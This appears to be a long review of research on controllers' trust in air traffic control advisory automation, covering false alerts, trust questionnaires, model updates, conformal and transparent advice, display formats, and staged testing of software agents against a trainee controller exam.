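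The habits they describe also developed with tools that mainly detect conflicts. When software recommends a complete solution, the controller has many more features to judge. The weak cases may also be harder to recognise. A controller can easily remember that a tool overestimates conflicts during climbs, but a learned model may fail on some combination of wind, aircraft type and route that no controller would notice as a pattern.

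### Do false alerts make controllers ignore real ones?

People who see many false alerts may get into the habit of dismissing them, and then respond late to a real alert or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Patton reports it for automation that raises many false alarms. Automation that misses events makes people less willing to assume all is well when it gives no alert.

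Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in real American traffic. They used the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took and whether separation was lost. Of the alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and losses of separation were no more common there.

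This is probably because the controllers did not depend on the alert. They often acted before it sounded, so they must have already seen the conflict on the radar. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which reports an experiment with 88 people, proposes that trust affects behaviour only when people face a clear choice and have something at risk. Controllers who have already turned an aircraft have no choice left to make when the alert sounds.

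This is more reassuring for controllers who are watching their traffic closely than for those who supervise a machine, who may first learn of a problem with one of the machine's flights from an alert. The comparison also covers only five facilities, which may differ in traffic, staffing and training as well as in false alerts, and those differences could easily hide a weak cry-wolf effect.

Other researchers are more worried. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts in the United States were nuisances, and warned that such alerts distract controllers and can make them less responsive. Their estimate drew on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so it is not directly comparable with the 47%. It also does not measure how much harm nuisance alerts do.

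The most extreme false-alarm figures come from upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time. Alerts came about once a day, but an alert for a real conflict came only once every five or six months.

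*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* suggests that frequent false conflict alerts might cause a cry-wolf effect if they sound the same as other alarms. The controllers also had accurate tools, including a conflict probe and warnings of aircraft leaving their route or level. These tools could reduce the danger by letting controllers act earlier.

In this case, controllers' low trust in the alert is well calibrated. Persuading them to take it more seriously would take up their attention 313 times for two real conflicts, while letting them ignore it would remove the last warning in those two. Neither is acceptable, so the centre has to repair the alert.

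The evidence does not support a fixed limit on false alerts. A centre should instead measure how quickly its controllers respond to true alerts, and separate cases where they had already acted from those where the alert was their first warning. If responses in the second group slow down as false alerts accumulate, the controllers have started to ignore the tool. Averaging all responses together could hide the slowdown, because the early actions would keep the average response time low.

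### Trust questionnaires made for controllers

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why controllers accept or reject advice. The best-known one for air traffic control is the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), which Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) developed for EUROCONTROL in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*.

In the SATI questionnaire, controllers rate their overall trust in a tool from 0 to 100%, before and after a period of simulated work. They then rate seven components of trust: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. They also rate their trust in the other equipment, their colleagues, the pilots and themselves. The separate ratings may show a developer, for example, that controllers find a tool accurate but do not understand it.

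Four controllers tried an early version of the questionnaire in November 2000, and 20 tried the next version the following month. They could fill it in but objected to the main question. Most said that they either trusted a tool or did not, so "57% trust" meant nothing to them. Their confidence in a tool, however, varied with the situation. They would use a tool they trusted only if their confidence in it was high enough for that situation.

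These controllers use "confidence" to mean roughly what researchers call calibrated trust. A questionnaire with a single overall trust score therefore risks losing the most useful information. Goillau and colleagues proposed asking about trust as a yes-or-no question and about confidence on a scale, with separate answers for each tool. They warned that without separate answers, controllers would rate the whole system by its least trusted part.

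Another problem is that the failure rates controllers say they would accept may not match what they accept in practice. Just over half of the controllers said they would use a tool only if it met a minimum standard, which they put at 99.95% to 100% reliability. They accepted one failure a year, one in 100,000 uses, or none at all. Yet British controllers use a conflict tool even though one of them says half of its warnings about a climb are spurious. The psychologist Neville Moray, whose comments appear in the guidelines, recommended asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month.

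Controllers may also have reasons not to answer frankly. One feared that after an accident a judge would ask why controllers had relied on a tool they did not trust. That worry gives controllers an incentive not to report low trust in a tool they use every day, yet the centre needs to know when they distrust a tool they rely on. Anonymous answers would help, but the centre could not then compare them with each controller's behaviour.

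The controllers cared more about the kind of failure than the number of failures. They said they could forgive a tool for missing a complicated conflict, but would lose trust if it missed a single simple head-on one. This is only partly sensible for safety. Missing a simple conflict suggests that something basic is wrong with the tool, but controllers are also more likely to catch that conflict themselves, whereas they may overlook a complicated one that the tool missed.

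Simulations make trust harder to measure because no lives are at stake, and controllers have days rather than years to get to know the tool. Technical faults in the December trial also lowered the trust scores, so controllers were partly rating the simulator. Goillau and colleagues had not checked SATI scores against what controllers did with the tools, and the revised version of SATI they proposed was untested.

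Trust questionnaires written for any kind of automation are not an easy substitute. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared such scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and found that they measured two different things. A centre that switches questionnaires between trials therefore cannot assume that a change in score reflects a change in trust.

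### When an update makes experience out of date

Controllers need experience with a tool to calibrate their trust in it, and an update to a learned model can suddenly make that experience out of date. Retraining changes how the model handles many situations at once, so the model may improve on average and still get worse in cases where controllers have learned to rely on it.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, 700 about level aircraft and 300 about climbs. The controllers know the old version is poor at climbs. They check all its advice about climbs, which catches 85% of the errors, and accept its advice about level aircraft unchecked. They keep doing this after the update.

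| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, level aircraft | 98% | 93% |
| Correct advice, climbs | 60% | 95% |
| Correct advice, overall | 87% | 94% |
| Errors accepted, level aircraft | 14 | 49 |
| Errors accepted, climbs | 18 | about 2 |
| Errors accepted, overall | 32 | about 51 |

The new version makes fewer than half as many errors, but the controllers accept about 60% more of them. They waste effort on climbs, which the tool now handles well, and miss the errors in level flight. A supplier who reported only overall accuracy would call the update a clear improvement.

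Controllers may take a long time to discover the change on their own. Procter and Rouncefield note that UK controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector. If a new weakness appears at random about once every 20 hours, a controller working the minimum has a 50% chance of not encountering it in the first month and a 12% chance in the first three. With monthly updates, half of these controllers would not see the weakness before the next version replaced it. Those who did might not recognise a pattern from a single case.

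Trust may be slow to adjust in either direction. One controller in the SATI trials said that trust, once earned, stays fairly constant and returns immediately after a failure. That is sensible after a rare fault in an otherwise unchanged tool, but risky if the failure is the first sign that the tool now behaves differently. Zhong and colleagues cite research in which people who had lost trust took longer to start using automation again after a failure. An update that repairs a bad tool may therefore bring little benefit until controllers have seen it work.

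Before an update, the centre can run the old and new versions of the tool on the same recorded traffic and list the cases that only the old one handled correctly. These cases matter more to controllers than the tool's average performance, because controllers will be used to relying on the tool in them. The centre can describe the cases by features that controllers can see, such as "descents into the northern sector", and tell every watch on the same day. If nobody can describe the new errors this way, controllers have no practical way to adjust their checking.

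Controllers' scores for *d′* and *c* also apply only to the version of the tool on which the centre measured them. If an update changes the pattern of errors, the centre needs to repeat the test with the kinds of wrong advice that the new version produces. Controllers could not develop calibrated trust in a tool that retrained itself every night, because it would change faster than anyone could test it or get to know it.

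## Designing advice that controllers can check and will use

A controller who doubts a piece of advice needs something to check it against, such as their own solution or the tool's reasons. Designers can therefore make the advice resemble the controller's own solutions, which researchers call conformance, or show more of how the tool reached it, which they call transparency. Both can make controllers accept more advice. That improves safety only if controllers don't also accept more of the wrong advice, and most of the experiments provide little evidence on this.

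### Controllers who received their own solutions

Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts the way controllers do, but researchers could never be sure that its solution matched what a particular controller would have done. MUFASA, a European project that began in 2011, avoided this problem by recording how each controller solved a conflict and later presenting the recording as advice from a machine. *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst) traces the method to a 1987 experiment, which suggested that people may find more fault with automation than with their own work, even when the automation is a replay of that work.

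*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports the main experiment. The 16 participants, all from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, were twelve en-route controllers, three trainees near the end of their on-the-job training and one tower controller. Westin calls them experienced in the summary, but they averaged only 2.5 years in the job.

In the first week, each participant worked through 16 short runs without advice. Every aircraft was at flight level 290 and could change only its heading or speed, and each run contained one planned conflict. The runs used four traffic pictures, each shown four times, rotated and with the exit points renamed so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

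The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice. In the fourth week the controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflict. The rest were a colleague's solutions, which also resolved the conflict but did so differently, for example by moving the other aircraft or turning an aircraft the other way. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal.

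| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75%) | 145 of 256 (57%) |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Each controller probably went through the set twice, since sixteen runs per controller would give 256 pieces of advice rather than 512. In some runs unanswered advice lapsed, and in others it took effect automatically. This choice made no detectable difference, because the controllers nearly always answered in time.

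With the checking times in the earlier example, a tool saves no work once controllers reject one proposal in three. Controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues', a difference that could decide whether a tool saves any work.

However, busy traffic raised acceptance by as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 75% of the advice in busier traffic and 57% in quieter traffic. The planned conflicts also differed between the two, which may explain part of the gap, but Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. Acceptance alone is therefore a poor measure of good design, since controllers may accept more advice when they are too busy to evaluate it.

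MUFASA also can't show whether controllers would notice a mistake in advice that looks like their own work, because every proposal solved the conflict and the researchers had told the controllers so. The experiment measured preference among safe solutions, so testing whether controllers catch mistakes would require adding some unsafe proposals.

### Why controllers rejected themselves

The controllers turned down their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised them.

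To test whether controllers rejected advice because they were biased against machines, Westin told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but in the simulation the supposed source made no clear difference to which advice they accepted. Five people are too few to rule out a bias, but the result gives no reason to think that bias explains the one-in-four rejection rate.

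Inconsistency is a more likely explanation. Westin compared each controller's solutions to conflicts they had solved four times without advice. Each controller was consistent about the general plan, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, and whether to move one aircraft or both. They were inconsistent about details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. Controllers also disagreed with each other about how to solve the same conflict.

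Some controllers may have improved as they practiced with an unfamiliar display, so a solution from the first week could have looked clumsy to them by the fourth. A tool that learns from old recordings would have the same problem, because it would keep proposing what a controller used to do.

### Learning a controller's style from data

MAHALO, a later project in Europe's SESAR programme, replaced the replays with machine-learned advice. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, reports the project's results. The project tested three kinds of advice with 34 controllers. One came from a model trained on the individual controller's recorded solutions, another from a model trained on the whole group's, and the third aimed for the most efficient solution. The researchers also varied how much explanation the display included.

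Neither individual nor group-based advice had a consistent effect across the traffic scenarios, perhaps because the samples were small or the controllers were inconsistent. Personal models suited controllers with stable habits better than those whose solutions varied.

Controllers were less likely to accept the efficient advice if it made aircraft pass at a distance far from the one they preferred. These controllers also adjusted the advice more when the display included more explanation. This suggests a much simpler form of personalisation, in which a centre could let each controller set a preferred passing distance, above the legal minimum, without modelling that person's whole style.

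The survey also reports that MAHALO found explanations can backfire by revealing that a familiar solution is inefficient. But the 2020 paper it cites describes a system that was proposed and not implemented, so the idea is plausible but should count as a prediction.

Personal models can require a lot of data. In another study covered by the survey, a team recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and the models could predict only turns. Several other models also left out level changes, although some studies found that controllers prefer to solve conflicts that way. The same team compared the two controllers and found that the more consistent one accepted the other's solution only if it looked identical to his or her own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it was more efficient. Two people are too few to generalize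 from, but the result fits Westin's view that conformance matters most to experts with settled habits.

### The case against copying controllers

A tool that proposes what the controller would have done anyway may add little, and it may repeat the controller's mistakes. For example, an executive controller might habitually solve crossing conflicts by descending one aircraft 2,000 feet, and sometimes overlook a third aircraft at the lower level. A model trained on this controller's work will learn the habit. When it proposes the descent, the controller is likely to overlook the third aircraft again, and may feel more certain of the decision because the tool proposed it too.

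Westin accepts part of this. He expects controllers to use conforming advice more quickly and welcome it more, but he doesn't expect it to be better than their own solutions. He also warns that it can raise trust in a tool regardless of how reliable the tool is, and suggests that it may be most useful when a centre is introducing a new tool.

One study of controllers' consistency found that they are consistent about the plan but not the details, so a tool can copy the plan and calculate the details itself. If a controller prefers to send one aircraft behind another, the tool can keep that preference, work out the smallest safe turn and check it against every other aircraft in the sector. The controller can then recognise the advice quickly, and the tool has done a calculation the controller would have found tedious. This works only if the safety check doesn't learn from the controller's past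 decisions, because otherwise it could overlook the same problems the controller does.

Familiarity can also be traded against efficiency. A method described in the survey gives each candidate solution a score:

score = *w* × conformance + (1 − *w*) × efficiency

Suppose the controller's usual solution scores 1.0 for conformance and 0.4 for efficiency, the most efficient one scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a compromise scores 0.7 and 0.8. The tool proposes the usual solution when the weight on conformance, *w*, is 0.7, the compromise when it is 0.5, and the most efficient one when it is 0.1. When the researchers tried this approach, controllers liked the conforming advice best, the compromise nearly as much, and the purely efficient advice less. The tool should discard solutions that don't keep aircraft safely separated before it scores the rest, rather than include separation in the score, because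 familiarity cannot make up for an unsafe solution.

The survey proposes starting with highly personalised advice and gradually moving towards efficient advice as controllers get used to the tool. A few announced steps would be easier to follow than a continuous shift, which would have the same drawback as frequent updates.

Advice tailored to individual controllers also fits badly with teamwork. Westin points out that centres train planning and executive controllers to work alike so that each can anticipate the other. If the tool adapted to each controller, the same traffic could produce different advice after a change of shift. Advice based on the methods a centre teaches would avoid this and need far less data from each person. It would suit some controllers less well, but it looks like the better starting point for a shared sector.

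### How much to explain

Controllers don't need an explanation from every tool. In ERASMUS, an earlier European project, software adjusted aircraft speeds more than 15 minutes before a conflict. The changes, of up to 10%, were too small for controllers to notice. The software removed up to 80% of conflicts, and half of the controllers asked saw no need for access to its reasoning. Omitting the explanation is reasonable if the software alone is responsible for the speed changes, but a controller who is supposed to check them needs an explanation that makes checking possible.

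The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), in which 131 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

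In half of the missions, the program showed only the weight it gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations and the conditions it had taken into account.

| | Less explanation | More explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Right choices per 100 missions | 82.5 | 86.5 |
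| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two because 75 of every 100 recommendations were correct. The extra explanation made the students faster and more accurate and slightly reduced their workload. It raised *d′*, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, but also made the students more willing to agree with the advice.

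Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more correct advice. The students still accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100 missions, even though the fuller display contained the evidence against them. The chart lacked the symbol for any condition the program had overlooked and showed a wrong number where it had miscalculated.

A tool's explanation can look complete even when the tool has overlooked an aircraft. Suppose it recommends descending LMN21 to flight level 330 because it has missed another aircraft at that level. The explanation will show LMN21 safely clear of PQR48 and leave out the third aircraft. An omission is harder to notice than a warning. A display could help by listing the aircraft the tool has considered and the clearance it assumes for each, and by marking on the radar picture any aircraft the tool has left out for lack of data.

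### Why confidence labels did not help

About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These labels reflected its accuracy, which was 90% when it was highly confident and 60% when it was somewhat confident. Students who saw the labels took longer over the less confident advice and rejected more of it, but they made no more right choices overall than students without labels.

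The numbers for a block of 100 missions show why.

| Errors per 100 missions | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, program somewhat confident | about 5 of 20 | |
| Wrong advice accepted, program highly confident | about 2 of 5 | |
| Wrong advice accepted, total | about 7 of 25 | about 7 of 25 |
| Correct advice rejected, total | about 8 of 75 | about 9 of 75 |

The students caught more errors when the program reported lower confidence, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and they became less careful when it reported high confidence. They could tell from the label how suspicious to be, but not what to look for. A conflict display that colours its predictions by probability has the same weakness.

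Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did benefit from confidence information. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. A label is most useful when it leads to a different action. A planning controller who sees "somewhat confident" could wait two minutes for a better prediction, which the students couldn't do. Confidence information may also help people who have other work to do at the same time, as controllers normally do, so the negative result with students may not apply to controllers.

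### Letting users choose the explanation

Fuller explanations take up space and attention, so a designer may prefer to show them only on request. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, in which 73 and 88 students did a similar task using a program that was right 80% of the time. The students chose how much explanation to see in some missions, and the amount was fixed in others.

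Students asked for the fuller explanation in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Across both, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it. In the first experiment, students asked for it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate with the choice than with a fixed display, and in the first experiment their workload ratings were higher with the choice.

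Controllers would probably open the explanation for complicated advice, but they may accept a simple-looking descent without opening it, even if an error would be just as dangerous. This is a reason for control centres not to hide safety information behind a click.

These experiments also weaken the earlier result. The fuller explanation, when fixed, didn't reliably improve the students' ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, although it made correct decisions faster in the second. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the two with four earlier experiments, people given the fuller explanation again accepted more correct advice and decided faster, with lower workload and higher trust, but they were still no better at rejecting wrong advice. In the second experiment, the fuller explanation helped students who saw it in the last block of missions but not those who saw it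 in the first, so people may need practice before they can use it.

The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to controllers. Besides the usual differences between the two groups, the students learned after each decision whether they had been right, whereas a controller may never find out whether rejected advice was correct. Controllers would also not tolerate a tool that was wrong in a quarter of cases. The failure to catch more errors deserves more weight, because it recurred across the pooled experiments and because a busy controller has less time to study a chart than a student with 25 seconds and no other task.

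### Heat maps and storyboards

ARTIMATION, another European project, developed explanations for controllers themselves. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes software that solves conflicts with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm creates many sets of flight paths and scores each on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats the process until it has a good solution.

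The team showed the result in three ways. The "black box" display gave only the chosen solution, with the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the other paths that the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red. A controller could see from the map that one aircraft had to turn left and how long it could delay the turn before the green area ended.

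The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit" solution, which is what the controller would have to do if they didn't act straight away. Nine controllers tried the three displays in an hour-long simulation and gave their opinions in questionnaires and interviews.

A heat map is easy to misread. Each solution the algorithm tries is a set of paths for several aircraft, so a green path for one aircraft may be safe only if another aircraft also turns. A controller who follows the green area for the first and leaves the second alone could create a conflict. The map would be safer if it recalculated after each instruction, or showed only paths that are safe when all other aircraft continue as cleared.

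Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the heat map with the black box and measured workload from brain signals. Eleven participants had professional experience, averaging 15 years, though most now taught at the civil aviation school in Toulouse. The other ten were students there, close to starting work at a control centre. With the heat map, both groups had lower workload and were more willing to use the tool. The students thought the AI would affect their work more than the experts did.

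This is better evidence about controllers than the vehicle experiments, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe to use, because lower workload can also mean that people checked the advice less. A test that included deliberately wrong advice would show whether they still caught the errors.

Cartocci and colleagues also cite earlier work that found controllers value explanations most when the advice conflicts with their own judgement or when they have to document a decision. When the advice matches what they expected, an explanation is often unnecessary and may add to their workload. A tool could therefore show little with familiar advice and more with unfamiliar advice. But familiar advice can be wrong, so some information, such as the closest distance and any missing data, should always be visible.

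Explanations can also change how controllers prefer to solve conflicts. In another of Westin's experiments, nine trainees used two versions of a display. The more detailed one was easier to understand, but it led them to solve more conflicts by changing speed. The solutions they had recorded with the simpler display may no longer have been the ones they would choose. Designers should settle the display before they record how controllers solve conflicts with it.

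### Three ways to show one conflict

MUFASA's controllers saw their advice on a ring around the selected aircraft that marked safe and unsafe headings. The unsafe headings come from geometry. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around the other aircraft, and two lines from the selected aircraft that just touch it. If the selected aircraft's motion relative to the other points between these lines, the two will lose separation. The angle from the middle to each line is:

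angle = arcsin(5 ÷ distance between the aircraft)

Suppose LMN21 is flying east and PQR48 north, both at 450 knots and flight level 350, and they will reach the crossing point together. Eight minutes before that, they are 85 nautical miles apart, and the direction of their relative motion must change by at least 3.4 degrees for them to pass 5 nautical miles apart. Because the aircraft fly at the same speed, a turn by PQR48 changes that direction by only half as much, so any heading within about 7 degrees of its present one is unsafe. That figure grows to 14 degrees with four minutes left and 27 degrees with two.

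A tool could present this conflict as a single instruction ("PQR48 turn left 10 degrees"), as a ranked list of solutions, or as the ring of headings without a recommendation. For an earlier tool, CORA, EUROCONTROL planned a ranked list based on solutions that groups of controllers had given.

None of the experiments above timed all three formats on the same conflict, so the times below are assumptions. As before, checking the first proposal takes 20 seconds and solving the conflict without help takes 30. Checking each further option takes 10 seconds, because the controller already understands the conflict. Choosing from the ring takes 25 seconds. The averages use the two rejection rates from MUFASA and assume the second option on the list is always acceptable.

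| Format | Average time if controllers reject 25% of first proposals | If they reject 43% | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 27.5 seconds | 33 seconds | Accepting it because nothing on the screen shows a problem |
| Ranked list | 22.5 seconds | 24 seconds | Taking the top option unread, or assuming that the list is complete |
| Safe and unsafe headings | 25 seconds | 25 seconds | Choosing a heading too close to the unsafe ones, or forgetting what the ring leaves out |

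A single instruction is quickest when it is right but gives the controller no alternative when it is wrong. A list of three options saves time only if controllers check them in order and stop at the first good one, because comparing all three would take 40 seconds, longer than solving the conflict without advice.

The ring can mislead controllers by appearing more precise than it is. With eight minutes left, a left turn of 7 degrees makes PQR48 pass about 5.2 nautical miles from LMN21, which the ring shows as safe. An ordinary speed error of 15 knots could reduce this to 3.8 miles. A turn of 10 degrees gives 7.4 miles, or about 6 with the same error. The ring should therefore include a buffer for prediction error, though this would block more headings.

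A ranked list suits the planning controller best because the next option is ready if, for example, the western sector can't deliver LMN21 at 330. The list should show who has to agree to each option and how long it will remain possible, as ARTIMATION's "limit" solution does. The planning controller usually has time to read this with ten or more minutes to go.

The executive controller needs faster advice that can still be checked. The best compromise is a single recommended heading drawn on the ring, as in MUFASA. The controller can see at once that a 10-degree turn avoids the unsafe headings, and can choose another heading if it suits the traffic better. MUFASA's ring ignored changes of level, so an operational version would also need to show which levels are free. Several of the Shannon controllers said that the ring tended to "drive" them and that they assessed conflicts less thoroughly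 when busy. A centre that uses such a ring should therefore test it in heavy traffic, with some of the recommended headings deliberately wrong.

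## Testing the tool and gaining approval

A centre needs to test a tool in several ways, with the riskier tests last. Using real traffic to test whether controllers catch the tool's worst errors is too dangerous, but some faults appear only in real traffic, so simulator tests will miss them.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, on recorded and simulated traffic | Missed conflicts, unsafe advice, errors when data are missing | How controllers respond to the advice | Advice that creates a conflict, or an aircraft left out without warning |
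| Controllers and tool together in simulation | Whether controllers catch errors, how work moves between them, how long takeovers last | Rare events and habits that take months to form | Controllers resolve fewer conflicts than with their present tools, or take over too late |
| Alongside live traffic, with the advice hidden from the controllers on duty | Faults in live data, unstable advice, the real number of alerts | Any effect on controllers | Unsafe advice, or many more errors than in simulation |
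| Limited use, in one sector or at quiet times | Shortcuts, disagreements with neighbouring sectors, early changes in habits | Rare events and heavier traffic | Results outside limits that the centre set beforehand |

If a tool fails, the developer may have to repeat earlier stages too, because controllers' results apply only to the version they tested.

### An exam for software

One way to test software on its own is to give it the exam that trainee controllers take. New controllers at NATS spend five months on a basic course, with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for agents, programs that control simulated aircraft by themselves, and called their version Machine Basic Training.

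The agents' exam is based on the 39 objectives that the college tests in practical exercises, such as identifying separation problems. These objectives fall under six competencies, of which the exam covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination but not communication or human factors. Agents send their clearances as text and can send several at once, whereas a controller on the radio can speak to only one pilot at a time. The agreements with neighbouring sectors are already in place when an exercise begins. An agent could therefore pass without being able to negotiate a flight level with another sector or keep up with a busy radio frequency.

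The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises, which are kept secret from both agents and trainees. An instructor watches each exercise, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". An assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small isolated error rarely fails a candidate, but a repeated one can.

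College staff designed the conflicts in the exercises by hand, so a simulator that moved aircraft differently could remove those conflicts. To check for this, the team replayed trainees' clearances in Project Bluebird's digital twin. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, and at least 92% of aircraft in each exercise stayed within half the separation minimum of their original paths. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

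The exam also depends on instructors agreeing about what they see. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Two measures of agreement, on which 1 means that everyone ranks the runs identically, came to 0.59 (the average Spearman's ρ) and 0.64 (Kendall's *W*). These are really one result, because for *m* instructors:

ρ = (*m* × *W* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

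With seven instructors and a *W* of 0.64, this gives 0.58. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. It is far better than chance, and the instructors agreed about agents as well as they did about trainees, but it is moderate for an exam that might one day help decide whether software may control aircraft. Averaging three instructors' grades would raise the reliability to about 0.81, according to a standard formula for combining raters. A centre that adopted the exam should therefore have several instructors grade each run.

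Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, were tested. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and levels, and repeatedly adjusts them in search of the most efficient safe plan.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
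| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made reaching the agreed exit level a condition of every plan, but its solutions looked less like the methods the college teaches. Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels three times in January, and its plans seemed short-sighted. Hawk's developers used the written reports to change its rules so that it found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft reached its exit level.

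### No loss of separation, but still unsafe

Neither agent let two aircraft come too close, but both failed on safety because they had not ensured separation in the sense that NATS teaches its trainees. The assessor found several such cases for Falcon and six for Hawk, plus one unsafe clearance that Hawk had tried to correct by turning the aircraft.

Suppose an agent clears an aircraft to climb through the level of another coming towards it, both at 450 knots. The agent predicts that the first aircraft will be 1,000 feet above the other when they are 8 nautical miles apart. They are closing at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they will be 5 nautical miles apart 12 seconds later. If the pilot starts the climb 15 seconds late, they lose separation. If the pilot starts on time in the exercise, there will be no loss of separation, but an instructor will still fail the clearance because nothing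 would have kept the aircraft apart if the pilot had been slow. The safe clearance would have stopped the climb below the other aircraft, as in the earlier NATS example.

The college's standard seems right for software as long as a controller is the backup. If the program stops or the radio fails, the controller must take over whatever the program has left unfinished, possibly with seconds to act. If neither could fail, the program could perhaps safely give clearances that a person should not, because it can check a climb at every radar return, while a person may forget to monitor it.

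An agent that passed all four competencies would be at roughly the level of a trainee finishing the first course, not a licensed controller. Showing whether it gives good advice to a person would require a different test.

### Testing the controllers and the tool together

A sound trial puts licensed controllers in both the tactical and strategic positions, since a tool can make one controller's job easier by adding to the other's work. The controllers should know the sector and have practised with the tool until its controls no longer slow them down. The trial should compare the new tool with the tools they use now, because comparing it with paper strips, or with nothing, would credit it with benefits that the centre already has.

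Each pair of controllers should handle equivalent traffic using both sets of tools, with the flights renamed so that nobody recognises them. Half of the pairs should start with the new tool and half with the old, so that practice favours neither. The test should include realistic peaks, with telephone calls, storms and pilots who ask for a clearance again. It should also include quiet sessions as long as a normal spell at the screen.

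Researchers should make some of the tool's advice wrong during the test. They should tell the controllers that faults may occur, as they may at work, but not when or what kind. For each conflict that the faulty tool misses or hides, researchers should place a matching conflict in the run with the present tools. If controllers find 90% of the matching conflicts with their present tools but only 70% of the originals with the new one, the new tool has made them worse at finding the conflicts it misses or hides. Without the matching conflicts, researchers could not tell whether the 70% was due to the tool or to the difficulty of the conflicts.

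Before the first run, researchers should decide what they will measure and what result would count as failure. If they test 20 unrelated measures at the usual 0.05 threshold, a tool with no effect has a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference. Someone who chooses the measures afterwards can nearly always find one that improved.

They should also avoid treating "no significant difference" as proof that the new tool is as safe as the old, because a small trial will usually find no significant difference even when there is a real one. They should instead ask whether the trial can rule out a decline large enough to matter. Suppose controllers resolve 90% of difficult conflicts with either set of tools. The trial then needs about 110 conflicts with each set, or nine per pair if there are twelve pairs, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 10 percentage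 points at the usual one-sided 5% level. Ruling out a drop of 5 points takes about 445 with each set. The real numbers would be higher because conflicts that the same pair handles are not fully independent.

### What 200 hours can show

Even a large trial says little about how often aircraft would lose separation. If losses happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*). The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

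*r* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *T* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

| Hours without a loss of separation | Highest plausible rate per hour | Equivalent to one loss every |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the three exercises of Machine Basic Training) | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 200 | 0.015 | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
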